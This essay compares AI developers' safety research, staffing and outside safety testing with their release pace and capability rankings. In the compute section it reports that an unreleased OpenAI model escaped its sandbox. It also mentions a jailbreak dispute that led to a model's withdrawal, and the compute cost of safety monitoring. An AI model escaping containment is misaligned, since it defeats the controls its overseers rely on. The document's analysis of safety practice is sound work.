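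Conference papers avoid some of these problems, because the same reviewers judge every company's submissions. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences, accepted 55,794 papers from 2019 to 2026, not counting NeurIPS 2026. A language model classified 2,328 of them (4.2%) as AI safety, based on their titles and abstracts. It put truthfulness, fairness and ordinary reliability in separate classes, so this definition is narrower than the one Strauss and colleagues used. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

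Google DeepMind authors appear on 107 of these safety papers, OpenAI authors on 74 and Anthropic authors on 51. These counts give a company full credit for a paper even if it supplied only one author out of ten. Google DeepMind led 42 of its 107 papers. Ranked by papers led, it comes third, behind MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers, with 48, and Mila, a research institute in Montreal, with 46.

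Counting by lead organisation is also biased. A fellowship programme such as MATS can get credit for a paper that mentions it only in the acknowledgements, while the company researchers who mentored the fellow get none. Mila's total is too high because the sorting sometimes credited it with papers its members had only co-written or mentored, but did not do the same for companies. Counting by lead organisation shows how much research starts at a company, whereas counting every affiliation shows how widely its researchers collaborate.

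The conference figures exclude blog posts, company reports and papers never submitted to a conference. A good deal of safety research appears only in these forms, so the figures are likely to omit more of the work of a company that relies on its own website, as Anthropic often does.

### Safety as a share of published research

Google DeepMind publishes much more than its rivals. After dividing credit for joint papers, Strauss and colleagues attribute 969 papers on generative AI to it, compared with 64 to OpenAI and 62 to Anthropic. It could therefore lead every count of safety papers while devoting a smaller share of its research to safety than its rivals do. Comparing safety papers as a share of each company's total would correct for this.

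*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) tries to estimate the share of each company's research that is about safety. It first gives a ranking that it says is common in the AI safety community, with Anthropic putting the most into safety, Google DeepMind and OpenAI tied for second, and Meta and xAI lower. It then examines 59 research posts by OpenAI from 2016 to 2025, 86 by Anthropic from 2021 to 2025, and 233 Google DeepMind papers from 2023 onwards. One of Google's Gemini models used each title to estimate the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. The safety probability was rounded to classify each title as safety or not, and a curve fitted to the results showed how each company's share had changed over time.

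Anthropic's share fell markedly, while OpenAI's rose and Google DeepMind's rose slightly. According to the analysis, Anthropic's reputation as the safety company comes mostly from its output around 2023, and someone who looked only at recent publications might rank it level with OpenAI. But the uncertainty ranges for the three companies overlap or nearly overlap, even at the fairly loose 90% level, so the data don't establish a new ranking.

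The count did not cover a separate site where Anthropic publishes many of its alignment posts, including work on honesty tests, lie detection and a joint evaluation exercise with OpenAI. Part of Anthropic's apparent fall may therefore reflect where it puts its safety posts, while its main research page fills up with other subjects. The comparison with Google DeepMind is also weak, because that company publishes a lot of work on scientific uses of AI. This work lowers its safety share but doesn't show how it divides the effort that goes into Gemini.

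The main problem with shares is that a company can raise its safety share by keeping capability research secret, and even a complete list of publications would not solve this. If a company produces 20 safety papers and 80 capability papers a year and publishes them all, its safety share is 20%. If it keeps 60 of the capability papers secret, the share rises to 50%, although its research has not changed. Frontier developers seldom publish the methods that make their best models more capable, so the second case is close to normal practice. This secrecy makes a company look more devoted to safety, and companies in a tight commercial race have the most reason for it.

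### Research that companies keep to themselves

Companies hold back safety research too, sometimes to protect a product or to keep information from attackers. Delaney and colleagues add that the work may have national security implications, or that nobody may want to spend time writing it up. They suspect that robustness research is especially likely to stay unpublished, whereas interpretability research is relatively harmless to publish. A company that concentrates on interpretability, as Anthropic did in their sample, will therefore appear to do more safety research in a count of papers than one that puts the same effort into defences against misuse.

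Google DeepMind is the clearest case of a company publishing less. Strauss and colleagues found some decline across institutions in papers on generative AI between 2023 and 2024, with a particularly steep drop at Google DeepMind. They cite an April 2025 Financial Times report by Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris that the company had slowed its research releases to keep a competitive edge. They also point to its change from a pure research laboratory into the home of Gemini. Their figures cover all generative AI research, so they don't show how much its safety publications fell. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* adds a second-hand report, from its author's personal contacts, that safety researchers at Google DeepMind find it harder than researchers elsewhere to get resources or permission to publish. This is weak evidence on its own, though it fits the Financial Times story.

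When a laboratory becomes part of a product business, it may release products more often and publish less, even if its safety researchers are doing the same work as before and circulating the results internally. Someone comparing its published research with its pace of releases could easily conclude, wrongly, that the company had cut safety research to release products faster.

All of these counts are poor measures of quality. A minor robustness result and a method that every developer later adopts each count as one paper. Citations help a little, but they favour older papers and popular topics.

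### Staff and computing power

In principle, headcounts include people whose safety work is not published. For the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (also published in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*), Olson (2026) asked the companies for staff figures and got none. She then asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to estimate them from LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic had 119 of them, nearly a third.

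The estimate could be too high or too low. Glass.ai included people on temporary fellowships and participants in "bug bounty" schemes, who report security flaws for a reward and are often not employees. It also tried to include staff with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", whose profiles may not show what they do. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the figures too low and declined to supply better ones. Anthropic said that safety was "not siloed into one function" and that 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI. The objection is plausible, since somebody who trains a model to follow instructions may be doing alignment and product work at the same time. Because of this overlap, no headcount can separate the two cleanly, including one made by the company itself.

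A headcount also doesn't measure how much influence the staff have. Olson notes that one person was the main author of Anthropic's "constitution", the document that sets out how Claude should behave. A larger team can have less influence. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) that people there who focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence were "increasingly marginalized".

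On 30 November 2026, in the essay that announced a six-week delay to Anthropic's next model, Amodei said the company was transferring more than 100 technical employees, including some senior team leaders, to safety projects. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of others, and that the projects cover alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the staff are coming from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models) teams. If Glass.ai's figure from March was roughly right, the transfers would about double the number of people working on safety at Anthropic, though Glass.ai and Anthropic may define the work differently.

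These transfers are better evidence about release speed than another hundred papers would be. The people come from the teams that build and run the models, so moving them is a development tax in Leike's sense and could slow later releases. Publication counts will barely reflect this tax, because security and monitoring produce few papers. For example, Mathur reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. However, the figures come from the company's chief executive, in an essay that also argues for regulation. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that the announcement came amid mounting criticism from the AI safety community, which gave Anthropic a reason to publicise the figures.

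Comparable figures for computing power are even harder to find. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to safety research when it set up its "Superalignment" team. Within a year, it had dissolved the team and both leaders had left, according to Mint. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety in August 2026, after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

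OpenAI's 2023 promise concerned a share of all its computing power, while the overhead of about 20% in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, is relative only to the work being monitored. If that work used 30% of OpenAI's computing power, monitoring would add only about 6% to the total, and it might not produce any papers. Neither the promised share nor the overhead allows a comparison with Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

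### Rankings that hold across measures

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI can finish in six possible orders. The counts of papers and citations produce four of them.

| Measure | Most | Middle | Least |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety and reliability papers, 2020 to March 2025 (Strauss and colleagues) | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Citations of those papers | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
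| The same citations with InstructGPT added | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
| Conference safety papers with any author from the company, 2019 to 2026 | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic |

Google DeepMind publishes the most safety papers of the companies, whether the count divides credit between authors, includes every affiliation or includes only the lead organisation. This is the most stable result. The company's size explains at least part of its lead, so the lead is a poor sign of how much it cares about safety relative to its other aims.

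Anthropic's lead in interpretability also looks solid for 2022 to mid-2024. From 2020 to early 2025, Anthropic probably devoted a larger share of its published research to safety than OpenAI did, since it published more safety papers out of almost the same total. The more recent count of blog posts suggests that the gap may have narrowed, but that count missed Anthropic's separate alignment site. Which of the two published more safety work in absolute numbers depends on the counting rule.

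The counts establish very little about Meta and xAI. Meta ranks last of the five companies in both rankings by Strauss and colleagues, but they did not collect papers from its website. xAI appears only in Glass.ai's count of 373 staff, and its share of them is not stated. The common belief that both companies do less safety research may well be correct, but it needs other evidence.

With so few companies, and a ranking that changes with the measure used, the correlation between safety research and product speed can be positive or negative. If OpenAI turned out to have the shortest time between releases of the three, companies with less safety research would appear to ship faster by Strauss and colleagues' count of papers, but slower by the citation count with InstructGPT added. Changes within a single company are easier to interpret, provided the definition of safety work stays the same,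 because a company's size and publishing habits usually change more slowly than how it assigns staff.

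## Release dates and the lead in capability

ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) reported that on 9 November 2026 Anthropic released its most capable public model, Claude Fable 5.2, and Meta released its smallest, Muse Ember. A count of launches treats the two as equal. The companies' order changes with the counting rule as easily for release dates as for paper counts, although release dates look like firmer evidence because they are public.

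### Intervals between releases

Epoch AI publishes a table of model scores and release dates that runs to 13 August 2026. The selection below takes one main version for each version number, namely the most capable general-purpose model. It leaves out smaller and specialist models, repeat previews, and the "Pro" editions that OpenAI sells alongside its ordinary models. (At Google, confusingly, "Pro" is the name of the main line.)

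| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jan–Mar 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 Feb) | GPT-4.5 (27 Feb) | Gemini 2.0 Pro (5 Feb), 2.5 Pro (31 Mar) | – | – |
| Apr–Jun 2025 | Opus 4 (22 May) | o3 (16 Apr) | – | Llama 4 (6 Apr) | Grok 3 (9 Apr) |
| Jul–Sep 2025 | Opus 4.1 (5 Aug) | GPT-5 (7 Aug) | – | – | Grok 4 (9 Jul) |
| Oct–Dec 2025 | Opus 4.5 (24 Nov) | GPT-5.1 (13 Nov), GPT-5.2 (11 Dec) | Gemini 3 Pro (18 Nov) | – | – |
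| Jan–Mar 2026 | Opus 4.6 (5 Feb) | GPT-5.4 (5 Mar) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 Feb) | – | Grok 4.20 (17 Feb) |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | Opus 4.7 (16 Apr), Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 (9 Jun) | GPT-5.5 (23 Apr) | – | Muse Spark (8 Apr) | Grok 4.3 (17 Apr) |
| 1 Jul–13 Aug 2026 | – | GPT-5.6 Sol (9 Jul) | – | Muse Spark 1.1 (9 Jul), 1.2 (5 Aug) | Grok 4.5 (8 Jul), 4.6 (12 Aug) |

Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came out in early September and Gemini 4 Argon in October. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates Fable 5.2 to 9 November, Gemini 4 Carbon to 10 November and GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November.

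The next table gives the median number of days between releases up to 13 August 2026. Models that a company released on the same day count as one release.

| Company | Release dates, all models | Median gap | Release dates, main versions | Median gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 18 | 23 days | 4 | 93 days |
| OpenAI | 16 | 37 days | 8 | 77 days |
| Anthropic | 13 | 41 days | 8 | 73 days |
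| Meta | 5 | 60 days | 4 | 92 days |
| xAI | 8 | 72 days | 6 | 82 days |

Google is the fastest of the five companies if every model counts, but the slowest if only main versions count. Anthropic moves from third to first when the count is limited to main versions. Google's position depends mostly on its "Flash" models, which are smaller and cheaper but not always weaker. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 157 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in August 2026, compared with 155 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If a Flash model counts as the main version whenever Google released no Pro model with the same number, Google's median falls from 93 days to 76.

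The four-day difference between Anthropic and OpenAI is also unreliable, because it depends on which releases count as main versions. OpenAI released version 5.3 only as a coding model, GPT-5.3 Codex. Counting it as a main version cuts OpenAI's median from 77 days to 53. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a similar borderline case for Anthropic because it outscored the larger Opus 4.1, and counting it cuts Anthropic's median from 73 days to 63. If both are counted, OpenAI's median is ten days shorter than Anthropic's.

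Medians also don't show long gaps between releases. Google went more than seven months between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon, but its median is 93 days with or without the autumn releases. Adding the autumn flagships changes the medians for Anthropic and OpenAI by about three days at most.

Ranking the companies by number of models gives yet another order. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), an article in the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, counts 44 major models from four companies between January and 18 November 2026: 14 from OpenAI, 12 from Anthropic, 11 from Google and 7 from Meta.

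A company that announces a model early and releases it late will look faster or slower depending on which date the researcher uses. In an earlier edition of its table, Epoch AI gives o3 a publication date of 20 December 2024 and a release date of 16 April 2025, nearly four months later. It also has two entries for Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, a preview on the 5th and a version not labelled a preview on the 17th.

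### Records on the Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150, and scores other models relative to them. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. A model sets a record if it scores higher than every model released before it.

From GPT-4's release in March 2023 to mid-August 2026, companies set capability records on 18 dates. OpenAI set records on 13 of them, Anthropic on 3, Google on 2, and Meta and xAI on none. In September, Fable 5.1 probably held the record for a couple of days before GPT-6 Astra took it, which would bring the totals to 14 for OpenAI, 4 for Anthropic and 2 for Google.

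| Counting rule, to 13 August 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One record per date | 13 | 3 | 2 |
| Every model that beat the standing record on its release day | 18 | 3 | 2 |
| One per date, without OpenAI's Pro and mini models | 11 | 3 | 2 |
| The same, also without GPT-5.3 Codex | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Separate records for reasoning and other models, as Epoch labels them | 14 | 4 | 5 |

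OpenAI's variants inflate its total, but it would still lead without them. The last rule treats reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, as a separate class. This gives Google three extra records for models that were the best of the older, non-reasoning kind but not the best overall.

Days spent in the lead are a better measure than records set, because a company that breaks its own record was already in the lead. OpenAI had the highest-scoring public model on 1,020 of the 1,248 days up to 13 August 2026, or 82%. Anthropic led on 15% of days and Google on 3%. Dropping the Pro and mini models changes none of these figures. GPT-4's first year accounts for about a third of OpenAI's days. After that year, OpenAI led on 75% of days, Anthropic on 21% and Google on 4%.

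*GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, in The Decoder, reports that the top model has changed 17 times since GPT-4, with a median stay of about seven weeks. The lead passed from one company to another only nine times by mid-August, because OpenAI often replaced its own model at the top.

Anthropic's most recent period in the lead is less certain than the rest. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, ProPakistani reported that it had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. Epoch AI's June table has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points, and its September table has Fable 5 ahead by 0.8. Epoch says it fits all scores together, so new results can change a model's score even when that model's own results have not changed. About a third of Anthropic's days in the lead (65 of 189) depend on this comparison.

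Fable 5 was also unavailable for part of that period. Anthropic withdrew it and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, from all users soon after the launch because of a dispute with the US government over a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards), according to the newsletter *DiffusionGemma breaks 1,000 tokens/second*. While they were withdrawn, the best model anyone could use was OpenAI's.

There is also an error in the opposite direction. Epoch's June table lists an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave only to selected organisations, without a score. Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, but it relies heavily on private benchmarks, and according to third-party notes titled *Epoch AI*, its results are not directly comparable with the public ones. If Mythos Preview was the strongest model at the time, the public record shows OpenAI leading on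 days when Anthropic was ahead.

OpenAI also has unreleased models. In November 2026 it published an internal measure of how well its base models predict text, where lower scores are better. Parekh read the scores from OpenAI's chart as about 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra and about 0.73 for an unreleased model. The more a company holds back, the further behind it will seem on any public index, so caution about release can be mistaken for a lack of capability.

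### The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI

One measure of Anthropic's distance from the frontier is how long it took to beat each of OpenAI's best models. The table uses scores from Epoch's September edition. For the Pro edition, it counts the weeks from the Pro edition's own release.

| OpenAI model | Release | Weeks until Anthropic beat it | Weeks until Anthropic beat the Pro edition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
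| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 22 | no score |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 32 | 24 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 26 | 17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec 2025 | 8 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 Mar 2026 | 12 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 Apr 2026 | 7 | 7 |

Anthropic was about half a year behind in 2025 and two to four months behind in early 2026. Some of these figures are sensitive to small differences in score. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.03 points below GPT-5, a gap far smaller than the index can measure, and treating the two as tied shortens the lag from 26 weeks to 16. Still, the lag shortened in both columns. OpenAI, in turn, took about 12 weeks to overtake Anthropic's Fable 5.

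Anthropic began 2026 about 5 points behind. The gap narrowed to 1.2 points in February, when Opus 4.6 came out, widened to 5.8 in late April and closed in June. At a rate of 14 points a year, 5.8 points equals about five months of progress and 1.2 points about one month.

On 13 August, Anthropic's best public model scored 162.5, OpenAI's 161.7, Google's 157.1, xAI's 156.2 and Meta's 155.2. At the same rate, OpenAI was three weeks behind Anthropic, Google about 20 and Meta about 27. The 90% ranges for Anthropic and OpenAI, 159 to 166 and 159 to 165, overlap almost completely, so the scores are weak evidence that Anthropic was ahead. The evidence that Google was behind them is stronger, although its range of 155 to 160 slightly overlaps theirs.

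In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch's index and Fable 5.1 scored 164, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. By late November, Parekh put the best public models of both companies at about 174. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also places Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at the top of the index. Epoch changed the index's statistical method in 2026, which may explain part of the apparent rise of eight points or more in under three months. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says that the new method gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models.

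Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ranked the companies below the top two differently from Epoch. In early September its index placed Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Meta third. Epoch's index had placed Meta last of the five three weeks earlier. A few days later Artificial Analysis reported a tie between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. In November Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to top the Artificial Analysis index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

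### Safety rankings beside speed rankings

The counts of papers and citations give four different rankings of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The table compares each with three rankings of speed. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, so the company with the most safety research is also the fastest, and a value of −1 means one ranking is the reverse of the other.

| Safety ranking | Shortest gap, all models | Shortest gap, main versions | Most days in the lead |
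| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety and reliability papers | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Citations of those papers | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Citations with InstructGPT added | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Conference safety papers | 1 | −1 | −0.5 |

Six of the twelve comparisons are perfect, three in each direction, and each column adds up to zero. With the conference count, for example, more safety research goes with faster releases if every model is included, but with slower releases if only main versions are. The periods also don't match well, since some safety counts go back to 2019 or 2020 and the release gaps start in 2025.

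Three companies can be ranked in only six orders, so perfect matches are common. If safety research had nothing to do with speed, the two rankings would still be identical one time in six and reversed one time in six. A researcher who would have reported either result has a one in three chance of getting one of them. The usual threshold for statistical significance is one in twenty, so no comparison of three companies can meet it on ranks alone.

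Five companies can be ranked in 120 ways, so two rankings would match perfectly or be exact reversals by chance one time in 60. That would count as evidence, but a result with two neighbouring companies swapped would not, because the chance of one at least that close, in either direction, is one in 12.

The best case for a link between safety and capability is that the ECI scores of 13 August exactly fit the ranking of the companies by reputation in the AI safety community (Anthropic first, Google DeepMind and OpenAI tied, Meta and xAI lower). Because that ranking contains ties, four of the 120 possible orders fit it and four more fit its reverse, so a random order has a one in 15 chance of fitting in either direction. The fit also depends on the date, since OpenAI was four to six points ahead of Anthropic in May 2026.

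Having dozens of releases does not solve this problem. Anthropic's 13 release dates make the estimate of its own pace more precise, but because they all come from one company, with one leadership and one set of policies, they provide only one case of how a company with its approach to safety behaves.

### Computing power, money, staff and age

Even if safety research and release speed were linked, greater resources might explain both, so the fairest comparison is between companies with similar resources. Anthropic and OpenAI come close to that in late November 2026. Parekh gives annual revenue run rates of $81 billion for Anthropic and about $70 billion for OpenAI, computing commitments of about $895 billion and $750 billion, and valuations of about $1.2 trillion and $1.25 trillion. Their best models have the same score. But this is only one pair of companies at one moment, and their figures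 were much less equal for most of the period that the release tables cover.

Statistical adjustment cannot make up for having so few companies. An equation that relates release speed to safety effort, computing power, funding, staff and age has six unknowns, which are the five effects and a baseline. With only five companies, the equation can fit any data perfectly, so researchers can learn nothing from the fit.

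It is also unclear which resources to adjust for. Epoch roughly estimates that xAI used more than seven times as much computing power to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used to train GPT-5, yet GPT-5 scored about three points higher. Training one model also uses only part of a company's computing power.

Some of the resources result from speed. Good models attract customers and investors, whose money pays for more computing power. FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), a Japanese newsletter, reports that Anthropic completed a share offering worth about $93.5 billion in November, along with a private placement of about $26 billion with seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. If a reputation for safety helped Anthropic raise that money, an analysis that controls for funding leaves out one way safety could make a company faster.

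A company's age matters most in the early records. Epoch's list starts with GPT-4, released when OpenAI was more than seven years old and Anthropic about two. Anthropic's Claude 2, released four months later, scored about 7 points lower. Much of OpenAI's time in the lead therefore reflects its head start, and a newer company with no interest in safety would probably have been behind as well. Experience and money do not guarantee a steady pace. Meta had both, but a year passed between Llama 4 and Muse Spark while it rebuilt its AI organisation.

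Comparing a company with its own past removes the effect of fixed differences between companies, such as their founding dates. Anthropic's median gap between release dates fell from 55 days in 2025 to 24 days in 2026 (up to mid-August), and its median gap between main versions fell from 87 days to 56. OpenAI's gaps barely changed, going from 37 days to 33 for all models and from 73 to 77 for main versions. But Anthropic's revenue, staff and computing power were all growing over the same period, so its faster releases do not show that it became less cautious or that its safety work began to help.

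Subtracting OpenAI's change from Anthropic's would remove the effect of anything that sped up the whole industry, such as better coding tools. The difference would measure the effect of Anthropic's safety choices only if the two companies would have changed equally without those choices and OpenAI did not react to what Anthropic did. The first condition is unlikely to hold because one company was growing from a smaller base, and the second does not hold because competing companies respond to each other.

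If Anthropic is taken as the safety-oriented company, it releases models about as often as OpenAI, and the remaining difference depends on which models are counted. It trailed OpenAI on public capability scores from September 2024 to June 2026, usually by a few months, before drawing level. If the safety-oriented company is instead the one with the most safety papers, it is Google, which trails by about five months in capability and releases less often only if Flash models are excluded. Neither company's lag can be attributed to safety work, because Anthropic was younger and had less money than OpenAI for most of the period, and Google publishes more research of every kind. Release records are also too coarse to rule out a small delay from safety work. A precaution that added two or three weeks to every gap between main versions would be undetectable, because the choice of which models to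 count changes a company's median gap by ten to seventy days.

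## The time between training a model and releasing it

Launch dates can't show a short delay, so this section looks directly at the time between training and release. Developers rarely publish the date training ended, so the public evidence is mostly remarks by company staff and the number of days outside testers had with a model before its launch.

### GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

GPT-4 is the usual example of a slow and careful release. It finished training in August 2022, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, and came out about seven months later, in March 2023. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August, eventually more than 50, to attack early versions of the model and versions with unfinished safeguards. Its own testers attacked the launch version on 10 March, days before the release.

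OpenAI wrote at the time that it had spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and repeated improvement, partly because it worried that a race between developers would lower safety standards. If that account is accurate, the company chose to delay the release by months out of caution.

But OpenAI also used the six months for product development. Ryan Lowe, who co-led alignment work at OpenAI, told Fortune (2023) that the company spent about six months after pretraining making the model safer and easier to use. Before this work, the pretrained model was so awkward to use that expert testers struggled to learn anything revealing from it. OpenAI advertised the finished model as 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer forbidden requests and 40% more likely to give factual answers. Customers would pay for the better answers whatever they thought about safety.

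Leike's figure for turning a pretrained model into an assistant is about three months. If GPT-4 needed that much work anyway, a rough guess is that caution accounted for about three of the six months, or less if a bigger model took longer to fine-tune.

The record for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is vaguer. In January 2025 Amodei wrote that Anthropic had trained it 9 to 12 months earlier, but Anthropic had released two versions under that name, in June and October 2024. The gap between training and release was two to five months if he meant the June version, or six to nine months if he meant the October version. He also didn't specify whether "training" meant pretraining alone. A range of two to nine months is too wide to show whether Anthropic was slower or faster than OpenAI had been with GPT-4.

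### The Financial Times report of April 2025

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests of its o3 model to a matter of days, compared with six months for GPT-4. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). OpenAI released o3 five days after the report. One tester called the change reckless and said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The sources blamed pressure to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

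The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports two further complaints. OpenAI had committed to specialised tests for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, in which staff first fine-tune a model on custom data to see what a determined attacker could get from it. It had reportedly run these tests only on older, less capable models. Testers also worked on checkpoints, intermediate versions of a model that the company keeps developing, and a former technical employee called this bad practice.

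OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed out that no common standard required tests with fine-tuning.

The contrast between six months and a few days exaggerates the change. GPT-4's six months included fine-tuning, whereas the "days" were the time evaluators had with a nearly finished model. METR also had longer than that with o3, 15 days according to OpenAI and three weeks according to METR. The newspaper's account could still be true, since its sources may have tested for other dangers or worked on a later checkpoint.

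o3 was also slow to reach the public, coming out almost four months after OpenAI announced it. The hurried tests came at the end of that wait, so something other than outside testing, perhaps further training, probably took up most of the time. The complaint about missing fine-tuning tests is more serious because it concerns which tests OpenAI ran, and a company can take a long time over testing and still run a poor set of tests.

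### How long outside testers have had

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists the testing periods that companies and evaluators have disclosed. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries could be wrong. The table shows the more precise entries and one later case. UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, and SecureBio is a biosecurity organisation.

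| Model | Release | Tester | Time before release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work; access four weeks ahead |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week |
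| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (restricted) | September 2026 | UK AISI | None |

The time METR had to test OpenAI's models grew from six days in September 2024 to three weeks in August 2025, then fell to two weeks. The Financial Times report appeared during that increase. It may still have been right about other testers, but METR's experience doesn't fit a steady decline from months to days.

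Anthropic doesn't seem to give outside testers longer than other companies do, despite its reputation for caution. METR examined Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 in the same month and had about a week with each. Later comparisons are looser because the testers differ, but the periods Anthropic has disclosed are all short. Anthropic left UK AISI out of pre-release testing for Claude Mythos 5.1, the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. US organisations did get access, so this is better evidence about relations between governments and companies than about a rush to release.

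Many models had outside testers, but nobody disclosed how long they had to test. Google's only entry in the collection is "a number of weeks" for Gemini 1.5 Pro in early 2024, and Meta and xAI have none. The periods also leave out work by the companies' own staff, which may have started much earlier.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks. In the table, only METR's access to GPT-5 lasted that long. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that longer access lets testers design tests for the particular model, find faults in them and run them again. It also acknowledges that longer access takes up the developer's staff time and could interfere with the release schedule.

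The time left between testing and launch may matter more than the length of the tests. METR finished testing o1-preview three days before its launch, and gave OpenAI preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before that model's launch. UK AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 ended about four days before release, and SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5 ended two weeks before. A company can cancel a launch or tighten a filter in three or four days, but it can hardly retrain a model and test it again. These dates suggest that the companies expected to release on schedule and used outside tests as a last check.

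There is less evidence from later in 2026. METR (2026) listed what OpenAI let it use in testing GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not say how long it had access. The US government's testing centre has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In August, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had still not released the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

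### When testing lengthens the schedule

Testing delays a model only if the release waits for it, and it slows the pace of releases only if work on the next model waits too. Suppose a company finishes a model every 8 weeks, Anthropic's median gap between main versions in 2026 up to mid-August, and tests each one for 3 weeks, about as long as METR worked on GPT-5. If each release waits for testing but work on the next model continues, every model comes out 3 weeks later and the gap between releases stays at 8 weeks. If work on the next model also waits, the gap grows to 11 weeks.

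Every release then comes at least 3 weeks later than it otherwise would. The number of releases a year depends on how long the tests delay work on the next model.

| Weeks the next model waits | Interval between releases | Releases a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 8 weeks | 6.5 |
| 1 | 9 weeks | 5.8 |
| 2 | 10 weeks | 5.2 |
| 3 | 11 weeks | 4.7 |

Whether the next model also waits makes an even bigger difference to a company's distance from the frontier. If it doesn't wait, a 3-week delay leaves the company's public model about 0.8 points lower than it would have been, at the frontier's pace of about 14 ECI points a year. That loss stays the same from year to year and is too small for the index to measure. If the next model waits the full 3 weeks, the loss grows. Assuming each model brings the same improvement, a company that would have gained 14 points in a year gains about 10 instead,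 and falls another 4 points behind every year.

In this example the test team is idle for 5 weeks out of every 8, so a queue for testing can't be causing the wait. The next model must depend on the current one in some other way. The same engineers may have to fix any problems the tests find, or the next model may be a further-trained version of the current one and inherit its faults.
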